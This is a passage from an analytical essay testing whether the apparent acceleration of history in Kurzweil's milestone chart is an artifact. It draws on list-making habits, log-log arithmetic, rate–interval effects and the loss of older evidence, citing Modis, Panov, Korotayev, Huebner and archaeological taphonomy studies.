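Each row covers a tenth as many years as the one above, so at a steady pace it would hold about a tenth as many dates. The counts fall far more slowly. The first row has 69 dates in nine billion years and the second-last has ten in 900 years, so the later row has about 1.4 million times as many per year. The crowding towards the present is therefore in the lists themselves, and the buckets add its regularity. The counts also depend on which lists Modis happened to find. Without the three on human origins, the row for one to ten million years ago would shrink from 50 dates to 18.

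Because Modis grouped dates and not events, a milestone's name can be misleading. His sources disagree widely about the control of fire:

| List | Control of fire, years ago |
|---|---|
| *The First Humans*, edited by Göran Burenhult | 230,000 |
| Carl Sagan | 410,000 |
| Theodore Modis | 500,000 |
| Jean Heidmann | 1,000,000 |
| Phillip Tobias | 1,300,000 |

The canonical date for fire is 325,000 years ago, but Modis's own date for fire seems to have gone into the average for a different milestone, the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. The five dates in the appendix between 500,000 and 630,000 years ago average 556,000, close to the canonical date of 555,000 for *Homo sapiens*.

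Something similar happened with the invention of writing, which Boyer's list, Tobias and Modis put at 5,000 years ago and Heidmann at 40,000. The six dates between 29,000 and 40,000 years ago average about 35,700, very close to the canonical 35,800 for rock art, so Heidmann's date for writing was apparently included in the average for rock art.

The canonical list may even count agriculture twice. Sagan's list dates agriculture to 19,000 years ago and Modis's to 10,000. The canonical list, as Korotayev reprints it, puts agriculture at 11,000 years ago and techniques for starting fire at 19,200, but no list in the appendix puts those techniques near that date.

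Errors of this size barely affect the broad slope on an axis that covers billions of years, but they matter a great deal to any claim that a curve's close fit to the canonical dates is a discovery about history.

### A list from Moscow

The best evidence for independent agreement is a list by Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, who compiled it at almost the same time that Modis was working in Geneva. Korotayev, who was in touch with both, says that neither knew of the other's project. Panov's thirty references are eighteen Russian works, nine Western works in Russian translation and three works in English. Modis used none of them. Yet the curve that Korotayev fits to Panov's list has a convergence date only two years from the date for the canonical milestones.

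The table pairs each of Panov's twenty entries with the canonical milestone closest to it in age.

| Panov's entry | Date | Closest canonical milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago |
| Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | First complex cells, oxygen | 2 billion |
| Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million | Cambrian explosion | 430 million |
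| Rise of reptiles | 235 million | First mammals, birds, dinosaurs | 210 million |
| Rise of mammals | 66 million | Asteroid collision, first primates | 54.6 million |
| Spread of apes | 25–20 million | First hominids | 28.5 million |
| Human line separates from apes | 4.4 million | Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million |
| First stone tools | 2–1.6 million | First stone tools | 2.2 million |
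| Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000–600,000 | *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 |
| Standardised stone tools | 400,000 | Domestication of fire | 325,000 |
| Neanderthal culture, burial | 150,000–100,000 | Modern humans, burial | 105,700 |
| Advanced hunting tools, art | 40,000 | Rock art | 35,800 |
| Farming | 12,000–9,000 | Agriculture | 11,000 |
| First states, writing | 4000–3000 BC | Wheel, writing | about 2900 BC |
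| Empires, Socrates, Buddha | 800–500 BC | Democracy, Buddha | about 440 BC |
| Start of the Middle Ages | AD 400–630 | Zero, fall of Rome | AD 560 |
| Printing, manufacture | 1450–1550 | Renaissance, printing | 1461 |
| Mechanised industry | 1830–1840 | Industrial revolution | 1775 |
| Information revolution | 1950 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 |
| End of the communist bloc, global information | 1991 | Internet, human genome | 1995 |

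Korotayev stresses the differences, because they make the similarity of the two curves more striking. He finds that only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date on both lists. He considers the correlation very weak between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

He is right about that older stretch, where pairs like those in the table are easy to find. The ages of the canonical milestones fall by an average factor of about 2.3 at each step. With that spacing, any date lies within a factor of about 1.5 of a milestone, so closeness in age means little unless the events also match. For example, Panov's date for fire is closest to Modis's date for *Homo sapiens*, which is a different event.

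From 40,000 years ago onwards, however, the lists look much alike. All nine of Panov's entries have a recognisable counterpart in the canonical list, which adds only techniques for starting fire and modern physics. Panov and Modis didn't need to read the same books to arrive at farming, writing, the age of Buddha, the fall of Rome, printing and steam, because educated people in Moscow and Geneva would have learned much the same outline of history at school.

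Panov's older entries also follow a shared scheme. He identifies five of them with the starts of standard geological divisions, from the Palaeozoic to the Quaternary. His references include Karl Jaspers, the philosopher who named the age of Buddha and Socrates the Axial Age. They also include a work by Sergei Kapitza that Korotayev cites for the hyperbolic growth of world population, so Panov may well have had acceleration in mind before he chose his events.

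### Agreement on dates and agreement on importance

Two authors may both date European printing to the middle of the fifteenth century because the evidence supports few other dates. No comparable evidence shows that printing belongs on a list of the 28 most important events since the Big Bang. To decide that, authors rely on what their teachers, textbooks and museums treated as important. The lists behind the canonical milestones agree better about which topics to include than about dates, which often differ by a factor of several even though evidence could in principle settle them.

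A standard formula shows how much shared habits reduce the value of extra opinions. Suppose that n lists are equally reliable and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the lists is then only as reliable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent lists. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen lists are worth 15/8, or fewer than two. With a correlation of 0.2 they are worth about four, and however many more one collects, the total never reaches five. Nobody has measured the correlation for Kurzweil's lists, so these figures are only illustrations.

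Averaging removes the quirks of individual authors but not any bias they all share. If every author divides the recent past more finely because it is familiar, fifteen lists will show eras getting shorter as clearly as one list does, and probably more smoothly. Having raters score the importance of events without knowing their dates would help much more than adding a sixteenth list.

### Larger inventories and an apparent slowdown

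A long list might seem a fairer test than a short one because it leaves out less. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner used a chronicle of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that contains 8,583 events. He took the 7,198 most recent, starting in 1453, and divided the number in each year by world population to get what he defined as the rate of innovation. He expected this rate to rise exponentially if technology had no limit in sight, but a bell-shaped curve with a peak in 1873 fitted better.

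*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports that Huebner put the current rate at seven important developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner had used "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events" with no basis as a measure of innovation. Critics make the same objection to Kurzweil's lists. He can fairly ask whether every entry in Huebner's list deserves equal weight, but the same question applies to the fifteen shorter lists he uses himself.

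Huebner's result also contradicts era compression less than it appears to, because he measured events per person, while era compression concerns the time between events. Huebner himself says that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew even faster. Putting his population figures into his fitted formula gives about 26 events a year in 1900 and 36 in 2000. The average gap therefore fell from about 14 days to 10, even as the yearly rate per billion people fell from about 16 to 6.

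In this chronicle the gaps between events kept shrinking, but far more slowly than on the short lists. The number of events a year rose by about 40 per cent over the twentieth century, whereas Korotayev's curve for the canonical milestones more than quadruples. Still, 84 per cent of the chronicle's events fall in the last 550 years, so it supports era compression over the long run but gives little support to a steep acceleration within the twentieth century.

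Huebner's critics questioned what he had counted and what he had divided it by. John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, who expects a singularity, told Adler that innovation was disappearing "under the hood" as computers took over more of the work of design and production. Huebner replied that a development is probably minor if chroniclers of technology don't notice it. Smart may be right, but if so, no list compiled from what people notice can measure the pace, including the lists on Kurzweil's chart.

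Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. Dividing the number of innovations by the whole population would then make innovators look less productive even if they weren't. Huebner had partly anticipated this by looking at the United States alone, where patents granted to residents, per head of population, peaked in 1916, but those figures had started rising again in the 1990s. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a discussion of Smart's review that stbalbach (2005) opened on the forum MetaFilter, a reader quoted the review's finding that patents per head were back to 95 per cent of their 1914 peak. A revival on that scale is hard to reconcile with Huebner's claim that technology had already covered 85 per cent of the distance to its economic limit.

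The chronicle treats recent decades unevenly. Huebner notes that it has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, and argues that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. But a chronicler working in 2004 could have missed recent inventions whose importance was not yet clear, which would make the decline look steeper than it was. Nobody can tell from the list alone which error is larger.

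Other inventories broadly agree with Huebner's. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, Woodley found in 2012 that Huebner's numbers had a correlation of 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. Murray measured contributions to the arts and sciences partly by how much space encyclopaedias give to particular people. Huebner's numbers also had a correlation of 0.853 with an index based on Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. Woodley made another index by dividing the events in Bunch and Hellemans by the population of developed countries only. This index also correlated with Huebner's, which weakens Modis's objection about the denominator.

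These correlations are high, but encyclopaedias and chronicles draw on one another, much as Kurzweil's sources do. Murray's book also covers only 800 BC to 1950, so its agreement with Huebner can't show whether innovation slowed in the computer age.

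## Does the arithmetic of the chart create the pattern?

Kurzweil's chart might turn almost any set of dates into a sloping line. If it does, the agreement among the fifteen list-makers would prove little, even if they had worked independently. The suspicion arises because a milestone's age and the gap after it both depend on the milestone's date, so the chart partly plots the date against itself.

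### How age limits the gap

Suppose one milestone happened a years ago and the next b years ago. The gap between them is a − b. Since the next milestone has already happened, b can't be negative, so the gap can't be longer than a. Every dot therefore lies on or below the diagonal where gap and age are equal. On Kurzweil's chart, which has the oldest milestones on the left, the upper right half stays empty whatever happened in history.

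This is only a ceiling. A gap can be as short as one likes, and nothing in the arithmetic stops the dots for ancient milestones from lying far below the diagonal. They fall on a straight line if the ages shrink by a constant ratio. Let q be that ratio, so that b = a/q. Then

gap = a − a/q = age × (1 − 1/q)

If q is 2, every gap is half the age of the milestone that opens it, and if q is 10, every gap is nine-tenths of the age. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

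log gap = log age + log(1 − 1/q)

The last term is the same for every dot, so the dots form a line with a slope of 1. When the age grows tenfold, so does the gap.

The ratio q affects only the height of the line, and only slightly. With a q of 1.5 the gaps are a third of the age, and with a q of 10 they are 90 per cent of it. Those two lines are a factor of 2.7 apart, which is less than half a power of ten on a chart that covers about ten powers. Lists that differ greatly in how finely they divide the past can therefore fall in almost the same band, which helps explain why Kurzweil's fifteen lists seem to agree so closely.

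The ratio between the ages of successive canonical milestones is nearly constant. Every tenfold range of ages from ten billion to a hundred years ago contains two to four milestones.

### Korotayev's fit

Korotayev turned the gaps into rates, so that a gap of 100 years became a rate of 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. He used 27 of the canonical dates, beginning with the Milky Way. His method was free to choose the numerator, the convergence date and the power to which it raised the years left until then. The power came out at 1.003, which he rounded to 1, leaving the formula quoted earlier:

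rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for none, was 0.9989. Korotayev calls this "almost ideally accurate" and concludes that fairly strict regularities have governed evolution on Earth for billions of years.

Turning the formula upside down shows what it amounts to. The gap is the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054, or 0.487 times the time left. If 1 − 1/q is 0.487, then q is about 1.95. The formula therefore describes a list in which each milestone is about half as far from 2029 as the one before it. (The average ratio of 2.3 mentioned earlier is higher partly because it counts from 2000. Counting from 2029 adds 29 years to every age, which brings the youngest ages closer together.)

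The table compares some of the gaps in the list with those the formula gives.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap in the list (years) | Gap from the formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.95 billion |
| First mammals, birds, dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 | 158,000 |
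| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,440 | 901 | 715 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |

The formula is 44 per cent too high for the first mammals and 35 per cent too low for the first stone tools. These errors barely lower R², because R² compares them with the whole spread of the gaps, which run from 45 years to six billion. Extending a list further back can therefore raise its R² without making the formula more accurate. With ages counted from 2000, a line fitted to the logarithms of all 26 gaps has an R² of 0.9986. For the last seven gaps alone, from the wheel and writing onwards, R² is 0.985, although these gaps follow the rule about as closely as the others do.

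Korotayev writes that he had many complaints about how Modis and Panov selected and dated their milestones, and that he began to take their work seriously only when both lists led to almost the same equation. Neither Modis nor Panov had tried to fit this equation to his dates. For Panov's list, Korotayev found a numerator of 1.886, a power of 1.01, a convergence date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991.

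This is less surprising than Korotayev suggests. Any list with about the same number of milestones in each tenfold range of ages gives a power close to 1. The numerator depends on the number of milestones in the list. When the ratio between successive ages is a constant q, the numerator equals q/(q − 1), which is 2 for a ratio of 2 and 1.5 for a ratio of 3. If Modis had kept a hundred milestones over the same range instead of 27, the ratio would have been about 1.24 and the numerator about 5. The two numerators are alike because Modis and Panov both chose to name twenty-odd milestones. The agreement on the convergence date is a separate matter, because the date depends mainly on how the lists treat recent events.

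### What random dates would give

The log-uniform null model shows how straight a line to expect without any law. It places one milestone at 15 billion years ago and another at 5 years ago, then scatters 26 more between them at random on a logarithmic scale, so no milestone influences the next.

In natural logarithms, the range from 5 years to 15 billion years is 21.8 units long. The variance (a measure of spread) of values spread evenly over a range is one-twelfth of the square of the range's length, so the variance of the log ages is about 39.7.

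The scatter around the line comes from the differing fractions that the gaps make up of the ages. Let s be the distance on the logarithmic scale from one milestone to the next. The next milestone's age is then e^(−s) times as large, and

log gap = log age + log(1 − e^(−s))

In the model s doesn't depend on the age, so the line again has a slope of 1. The 27 distances average 21.8/27, or 0.81, and follow roughly an exponential distribution, with many short distances and a few long ones. If the average were exactly 1, the gap would be equally likely to be any fraction of the age between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a fraction has a variance of 1. For an average of 0.81 the variance is slightly larger:

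π²/6 − [1/(1 + λ)² + 1/(2 + λ)² + 1/(3 + λ)² + …] = 1.08

Here λ is 27/21.8, or 1.24. The expected R² is the part of the total variance that comes from the ages:

R² = 39.7 / (39.7 + 1.08) = 0.97

A list of random dates would therefore produce an impressive chart. An R² of 0.97 would normally be an excellent result in history or the social sciences, but here it requires only dates spread evenly over nine or ten powers of ten.

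Korotayev's 0.9989 is higher still, and the difference is too large to be luck. The scatter of the canonical milestones around the line has a variance of only about 0.046, compared with 1.08 for random dates. Every gap between them is at least a third of the age of the milestone that opens it, which would be true of fewer than one random list in a million. So the canonical milestones are log-uniform and also unusually evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

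The way people make lists explains the close fit at least as well as a real rhythm in history does. Modis's buckets alone would produce it. One date placed at random in each of a row of equally wide logarithmic buckets gives an R² of about 0.996, and if averaging keeps each date within the middle half of its bucket, R² rises above 0.999. Panov's list fits just as closely without Modis's buckets, but someone who can name only twenty turning points in four billion years is unlikely to choose two that happened close together. A high R² is weak evidence for a law because it could come from either a rhythm in history or a list-maker's wish to space out the entries.

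### Dates that don't give the line

Some critics go too far and claim that any events would produce the line. Kevin Kelly comes close to this on The Technium when he says that anything plotted on a log-log graph will seem to reach a singularity at the present. He also says, wrongly, that exponential growth makes a straight line on a log-log graph. It makes a straight line when the time axis is linear and the other axis is logarithmic.

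Different sets of dates do give different slopes.

| Spacing of the ages | Example (years ago) | Gaps (years) | Slope on the log-log chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 500, 400, 300, 200, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 |
| Square numbers | 10,000, 8,100, 6,400, 4,900, 3,600 | 1,900, 1,700, 1,500, 1,300 | about 0.5 |
| Constant ratio | 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 | 800, 400, 200, 100 | 1 |

The second row shows genuine acceleration, since its gaps shrink towards the present, but they shrink more slowly than the ages. Kurzweil's chart could have had that slope, or it could have been flat. If 28 milestones had fallen at random over the last four billion years, with every year equally likely, the chance that any of them fell within the last 10,000 years would be about one in 14,000. So the chart does show that the listed dates crowd towards the present, about as strongly as log-uniform dates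 would.

Dates can also crowd towards the start of a timeline. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) applied his method to the early universe, measuring time forwards from the Big Bang. He found that the rate of new developments fell in proportion to one over the time elapsed, with an R² of 0.999996, and he describes this curve and the one for the later acceleration as perfectly symmetrical. His result shows that the method doesn't always produce acceleration, but also that it produces hyperbolas easily, since any set of dates spread evenly over the powers of ten after a starting point will give one.

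Physics offers a reason for such spacing in the early universe. The first atomic nuclei formed within minutes and the first atoms after about 380,000 years, because each could form only once the universe had cooled to a certain temperature. Each tenfold increase in the universe's age lowered its temperature by a similar factor, so it makes sense to measure this history in powers of ten. Log-uniform dates can therefore have a physical cause, and in the history of life and technology that cause could be feedback.

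So the dispute should be about why the dates are log-uniform, which the chart can't show. Feedback would produce such dates, but so would authors who divide the recent past more finely, or a record that has lost most of its older events. Korotayev argues, without relying on the lists, that world population followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s. That evidence has to be judged separately, because a close fit to the milestones adds little to it.

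### Rates look faster over shorter intervals

Geologists and biologists have struggled with a related problem for decades. When they divide the amount of change by the time it took, short intervals nearly always give higher rates than long ones. Researchers can usually date recent changes more finely, so change seems faster in the recent past.

A random walk shows how this can happen without any real acceleration. Suppose a quantity moves one unit up or down each year, with equal probability. Many steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting point grows only with the square root of the time. After 100 years it is about 10 units, or 0.1 units a year. After 10,000 years it is about 100 units, or 0.01 units a year. The rate measured over the shorter period is ten times as high, although the process was the same in every year.

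Other processes give a stronger effect or none.

| Process | Rate over 100 years | Rate over 10,000 years | Slope of rate against interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady change in one direction, 1 unit a year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random walk | 0.1 | 0.01 | −½ |
| Fluctuation of about 10 units around a fixed level | 0.1 | 0.001 | −1 |

In *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, De Lisle and Svensson (2025) give the general rule that the slope of rate against time, again on a log-log plot, equals the slope of change against time minus 1. The rate therefore slopes downward unless the amount of change keeps growing at least in proportion to time. They consider such growth unlikely over long periods, because self-reinforcing processes soon run into limits.

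The classic geological example is Peter Sadler's 1981 work on sediments. Mud and sand settle in bursts, with pauses and erosion between them. A flood might lay down a centimetre in a day, which would add up to more than three and a half kilometres in a thousand years. The rate measured over the full thousand years is far lower because it includes the days when nothing settled or the river carried mud away. Comparing a recent flood deposit with an ancient rock formation therefore makes it look as if sedimentation has sped up enormously.

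Philip Gingerich described the same effect in evolution in 1983. He measured rates in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.7, per million years in a measurement such as the length of a bone. He also pointed out that the slope must be −1 if the amount of change is unrelated to time. Stephen Jay Gould discussed his results the following year in *Science*, in a paper whose title described the curve as "a psychological and mathematical artifact".

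### Tools, pots and houses

The effect also occurs in human culture. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological literature for simple dimensions such as the length of projectile points, the thickness of pottery, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the length of longhouses. He compared them with 503 rates for animal bodies, and allowed for some studies contributing many more rates than others.

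For cultural change, the slope of the rate against the length of the interval was −0.6, so an interval 100 times as long lowers the measured rate by a factor of about 16. The slope for animals was steeper, about −0.8. Perreault also plotted the cultural rates against their age and found a slope of −0.25, so artefacts ten times as old appeared to change about 1.8 times more slowly.

He argues that the loss of older remains leaves archaeologists with longer intervals between the things they can measure, and that longer intervals give lower rates. He thinks this explains "at least in part" why change seems faster in more recent periods. But he fitted the relationship with age and the relationship with interval length separately, so his figures don't show how much of the apparent speed-up would remain if one compared old and recent changes over intervals of the same length.

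Perreault's study also contains evidence of a real acceleration. After he had allowed for the length of the interval, culture still changed faster than bodies, and the difference grew with time:

| Interval | Typical rate, animals (darwins) | Typical rate, artefacts (darwins) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 |

Over a thousand years, a typical dimension of an animal changes by about 6 per cent and a typical dimension of an artefact by about 42 per cent. If these figures are representative, the arrival of culture sped up one kind of change, and the length of the measured interval doesn't account for the difference. But the figures don't show whether change accelerated further within human history, and a change in the thickness of pottery is very different from the start of a new era.

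The comparison also depends on which animals and technologies it includes. Inside Science reports on a later study, by a team that included Leroi, that compared cultural change with evolution in short-lived animals such as moths and snails. Perreault objected that one should ask how fast those animals would evolve if they lived as long as humans do. Leroi expected that including computers would probably have changed his team's results, because computers would almost certainly turn out to evolve very fast. Correcting for the length of the interval resolves neither issue.

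### Errors divided by time

Measurement errors can make a constant rate appear to accelerate. Suppose that bones in a lineage grow by 0.01 millimetres a year and that the error in comparing two bones is about 1 millimetre. Over 10,000 years the bones grow by 100 millimetres, and the error hardly matters. Over ten years they grow by only 0.1 millimetres, so most of the measured difference is error, and the apparent rate is about ten times the true one.

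In 2024, O'Meara and Beaulieu, in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argued that this effect explains most of the pattern in evolutionary data. An error has no reason to grow with the interval, so dividing it by the interval gives a hyperbola. They fitted measured rates with the formula

rate = h/t + mt + b

where t is the length of the interval, h/t is the hyperbola, mt a steady trend and b a constant rate. They applied it to five sets of data, which covered changes in DNA, two collections of body measurements, the formation of new species and recent extinctions. All five needed the hyperbola, and over short intervals it made up much of the rate. As a control, they simulated 25,000 evolutionary trees with a constant rate and no errors. There the method correctly found a constant rate.

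In their most striking test, they separated each rate into the amount of change and the time it took, reassigned the amounts at random, and recalculated the rates. A change that took one summer might now be paired with an interval of many millions of years. In the largest collection, with 5,886 observations of body size, the formula explained 86.9 per cent of the variation when they fitted it to the real data. When they fitted it to shuffled data and then applied it to the real data, it still explained 85.6 per cent on average. For the DNA data, the formula fitted to shuffled data did clearly worse than the one fitted to the real data.

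The shuffle shows that the amount of change had little to do with the time available, but errors need not be the reason. De Lisle and Svensson simulated populations in which natural selection keeps pulling a trait back towards a fixed optimum. The trait really does change, but it doesn't move further away over longer periods, so the rates again fall with a slope of −1. O'Meara and Beaulieu found that measurements over the same length of time varied greatly, with a typical spread of 59 per cent of the average, but they acknowledge that this figure mixes errors with real differences. Noise is therefore enough to explain the pattern, though it may not be the main cause.

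De Lisle and Svensson also reanalyzed six published datasets. For vertebrate body sizes they found a slope of −1.02, almost exactly the −1 expected if change and time were unrelated. For groups of species in the fossil record the slope was only −0.24, so diversity did build up with time. One dataset contained changes within a single generation, mostly in fish. These changes can't be evolution from one generation to the next, but their slope was −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1.

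They calculated that differences in the spread of time intervals accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation in the rate–time relationship across the six collections. That figure falls to 39 per cent without the body-size data, which cover by far the widest range of times. The arithmetic and the simulations are stronger support for their case.

De Lisle and Svensson write that researchers can correct for measurement error, and they recommend looking directly at how change accumulates over time. But O'Meara and Beaulieu consider plots of rates against time practically uninformative "even with corrections", and prefer to compare intervals of equal length, as researchers do when they measure the growth of old and young trees over the same number of rings. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used moving windows of 100 years and, contrary to expectation, did not find that the extinction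 rate was highest at present.

The canonical milestones still crowd towards the present when they are counted in equal intervals. If we count back from 2000 in thousand-year windows, the five most recent contain 5, 1, 1, 0 and 1 milestones, and the five before those contain none. Shuffling the gaps between milestones would remove the crowding, because the gap of six billion years would be as likely to fall late in the list as early. On average, half of the other gaps, including some of a century or less, would then begin more than six billion years ago. The order of the gaps therefore carries information, unlike the pairing of change and time in much of the data on body size.

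The length of intervals affects lists of eras less directly, through the evidence that list-makers read. An archaeologist with one layer for every 5,000 years can't see an invention that spread and disappeared within 300, and will see at most one change between consecutive layers. A historian of the twentieth century can follow such an episode from month to month. Someone who draws up a list from both their books will find more turning points in the historian's, even if people changed their ways equally often in the two periods.

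## Does the loss of old evidence make the past look slower?

Archaeologists have fewer layers to study from remote periods partly because most of what people made has perished. Wood, hide and fibre rot within years in most soils. Rivers wash away the banks where people camped, and since the last ice age the sea has risen by about 120 metres and covered the coasts of that time. Writing is no safer. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, and only seven survive complete. (People also forget events whose traces still exist, but that is a separate problem.)

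The loss of old evidence leaves early milestones out of any list, even one compiled by an impartial author. Whether it could produce the whole pattern of shrinking eras depends on how fast evidence disappears and whether the rate of loss slows with age.

### Loss at a steady rate

Suppose a notable event happens every 100 years, and half of all remaining traces disappear every 5,000 years. Four of these half-lives have passed since an event 20,000 years ago, so its chance of still having a trace is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in sixteen. The events we know of from that time would be about 1,600 years apart instead of 100.

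| Years ago | Share of events with a surviving trace | Average gap between them (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 100 |
| 5,000 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1/4 | 400 |
| 20,000 | 1/16 | 1,600 |
| 40,000 | 1/256 | 25,600 |

Anyone who took this record at face value would conclude that history had sped up sixteenfold in 20,000 years, although its pace never changed.

Steady loss can't explain Kurzweil's chart, though. On the chart, the gap between events grows about tenfold when their age grows tenfold. With steady loss, the gap grows fourfold between 10,000 and 20,000 years ago and sixteenfold between 20,000 and 40,000, and soon no events are left. Only about 72 events would have any trace today, and the oldest would typically be about 33,000 years old. Even if an event had happened every year, the record would reach back only about twice as far.

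A longer half-life doesn't help. With a half-life of a billion years, some evidence of early life would survive, but fewer than one trace in 100,000 from the last 10,000 years would have vanished, too few to make change seem to speed up over that period.

### Loss that slows with age

Some traces are much safer than others. The remains of a campfire on an open slope may wash away in the first winter, while those in a dry cave may last for 100,000 years. The vulnerable traces disappear first, so those that remain are mostly in safe places and disappear more slowly. The ages of bones near the surface of a deposit can also depart from the exponential decay that a constant half-life would produce. Terry and Novak (2015) proposed a model to explain why, and found support for its further predictions in 80 radiocarbon-dated kangaroo rat thighbones from a cave in Utah.

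Suppose instead that a trace's chance of survival is c/t, where t is its age and c a constant. Each doubling of age then halves what is left. A trace that has lasted 1,000 years has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and one that has lasted a million years has an even chance of lasting another million. If r events happen each year, the number that survive from between a and 2a years ago is

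∫ (r × c/t) dt, from t = a to t = 2a, = r × c × ln 2

This result doesn't depend on the age a, so every doubling of age contains the same number of surviving events. If events happen at a constant rate, the surviving dates are therefore spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and fall along a line like Kurzweil's.

For example, suppose one event happens each year, and the chance that evidence of it survives is 100 divided by its age in years. We would then have evidence of about 69 events from 100 to 200 years ago and about 69 from one to two million years ago, even though 100 events happened in the recent period and a million in the older one.

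The loss of old evidence could therefore produce the slope even if the list-maker's tastes had no effect. Whether it did is an empirical question, and archaeologists have measured the loss for part of the relevant period.

### Measuring the loss with volcanoes

Many archaeologists estimate ancient populations by counting radiocarbon dates, because more people leave more charcoal and bone to date. In 2007 Todd Surovell and Jeffrey Brantingham modelled how the loss of older material could affect such counts. They showed that in extreme cases a shrinking population could leave a record that looks like growth, as Crema (2022) recounts in *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates*. If a population has halved over the last 10,000 years and its traces have a half-life of 5,000 years, there were twice as many people at the start but only a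 quarter of their traces survive, so the number of dates doubles over the period while the population halves.

Correcting for lost evidence requires knowing how much there was originally, and volcanoes offer a way to find out. An eruption leaves deposits on land, where erosion can remove or bury them. It also sends particles into the air that settle on polar ice, which preserves them whatever happens on land. In *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction*, Contreras and Codding describe how Surovell and colleagues compared the land deposits with ice-core records in 2009. (Taphonomy is the study of what happens to remains after people or animals leave them behind.) The fewer dated deposits a period has relative to the eruptions recorded in the ice, the greater the loss.

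The resulting equation, which RDocumentation's *transformSPD* gives as the default correction in a widely used software package, is

n(t) = 5,726,442 × (t + 2,176.4)^(−1.3925)

Here n(t) is the relative number of deposits one would expect from t years ago if nature had produced them at a constant rate. Archaeologists divide their counts by it. Bluhm and Surovell (2018), in *Validation of a global model of taphonomic bias using geologic radiocarbon ages*, repeated the exercise with dates from non-volcanic deposits and obtained a similar curve:

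n(t) = 8,589.83 × (t + 1,020.62)^(−1.198)

The number at the front depends on the size of the dataset and does not affect comparisons between periods. The table shows how many times scarcer deposits of each age are than deposits from 1,000 years ago.

| Years ago | 2009 equation | 2018 equation | Survival as one over age | Half-life of 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5 | 1.7 |
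| 10,000 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 14 |
| 40,000 | 37 | 37 | 40 | 223 |

By 40,000 years ago, the measured loss of evidence is close to the rule that would make a steady history yield log-uniform dates. On Korotayev's curve for the canonical milestones, the gaps 40,000 years ago are about 39 times as long as those 1,000 years ago. If milestones disappeared as easily as ordinary deposits do, the loss of evidence could account for nearly all of the apparent acceleration between those dates.

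The loss of old deposits to erosion could not account for the pattern over the last thousand years. Extending the two equations to the present takes them outside the range for which they were made, but even then, deposits from 1,000 years ago are only about twice as scarce as new ones, while the gaps on Korotayev's curve shrink about 35-fold between the years 1000 and 2000. The equations also don't cover the millions and billions of years before 40,000 years ago.

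Contreras and Codding object to applying one global curve everywhere, because a river valley and a desert basin lose their sites at very different rates. In their simulations, including one based on the Coso Basin in the western United States, using the ages of local landforms gave better results than applying the global correction or making no correction. Surovell and colleagues had offered their curve only as a first approximation. Crema notes that several studies found the correction made little difference to their results.

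The shape of the curve is uncertain too. William Brown, in *Everything is not yet lost*, fitted several formulas to the same volcanic data, and a standard statistical criterion favoured a Weibull curve, which eventually falls faster than any power of the age. Two formulas that agree well over 40,000 years could therefore differ enormously at a million years.

Kelly, Mackie and Kandel's *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago* (2024) applies a correction for lost evidence to something close to an actual milestone. Beads, engravings and other symbolic objects seem to become much more common in the Old World between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago. If earlier ones had simply perished, the corrected numbers should rise gradually, but they still show a peak with no gradual rise before it. Kelly and colleagues add that research bias may explain much of the peak.

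This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but a correction of this kind only multiplies the number of finds, so an early tradition that left none still counts as zero. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* uses the belongings of present-day hunter-gatherers to examine this problem. People who express themselves in body paint, song and carved wood may leave nothing that an archaeologist would recognise as symbolic.

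### First finds and true beginnings

Palaeontologists call a related problem the Signor-Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, who pointed out in 1982 that the last known fossil of a species is almost certainly older than its last living member. This can make a sudden mass extinction look gradual in the rocks. Coelacanths, a group of large fish, seemed to have died out with the dinosaurs until a trawler caught one in 1938. Similarly, the first known fossil of a species is almost certainly younger than its first member, and the first known tool is younger than the first one made. The date of the earliest find, even if correct, is therefore only the latest possible date for the beginning.

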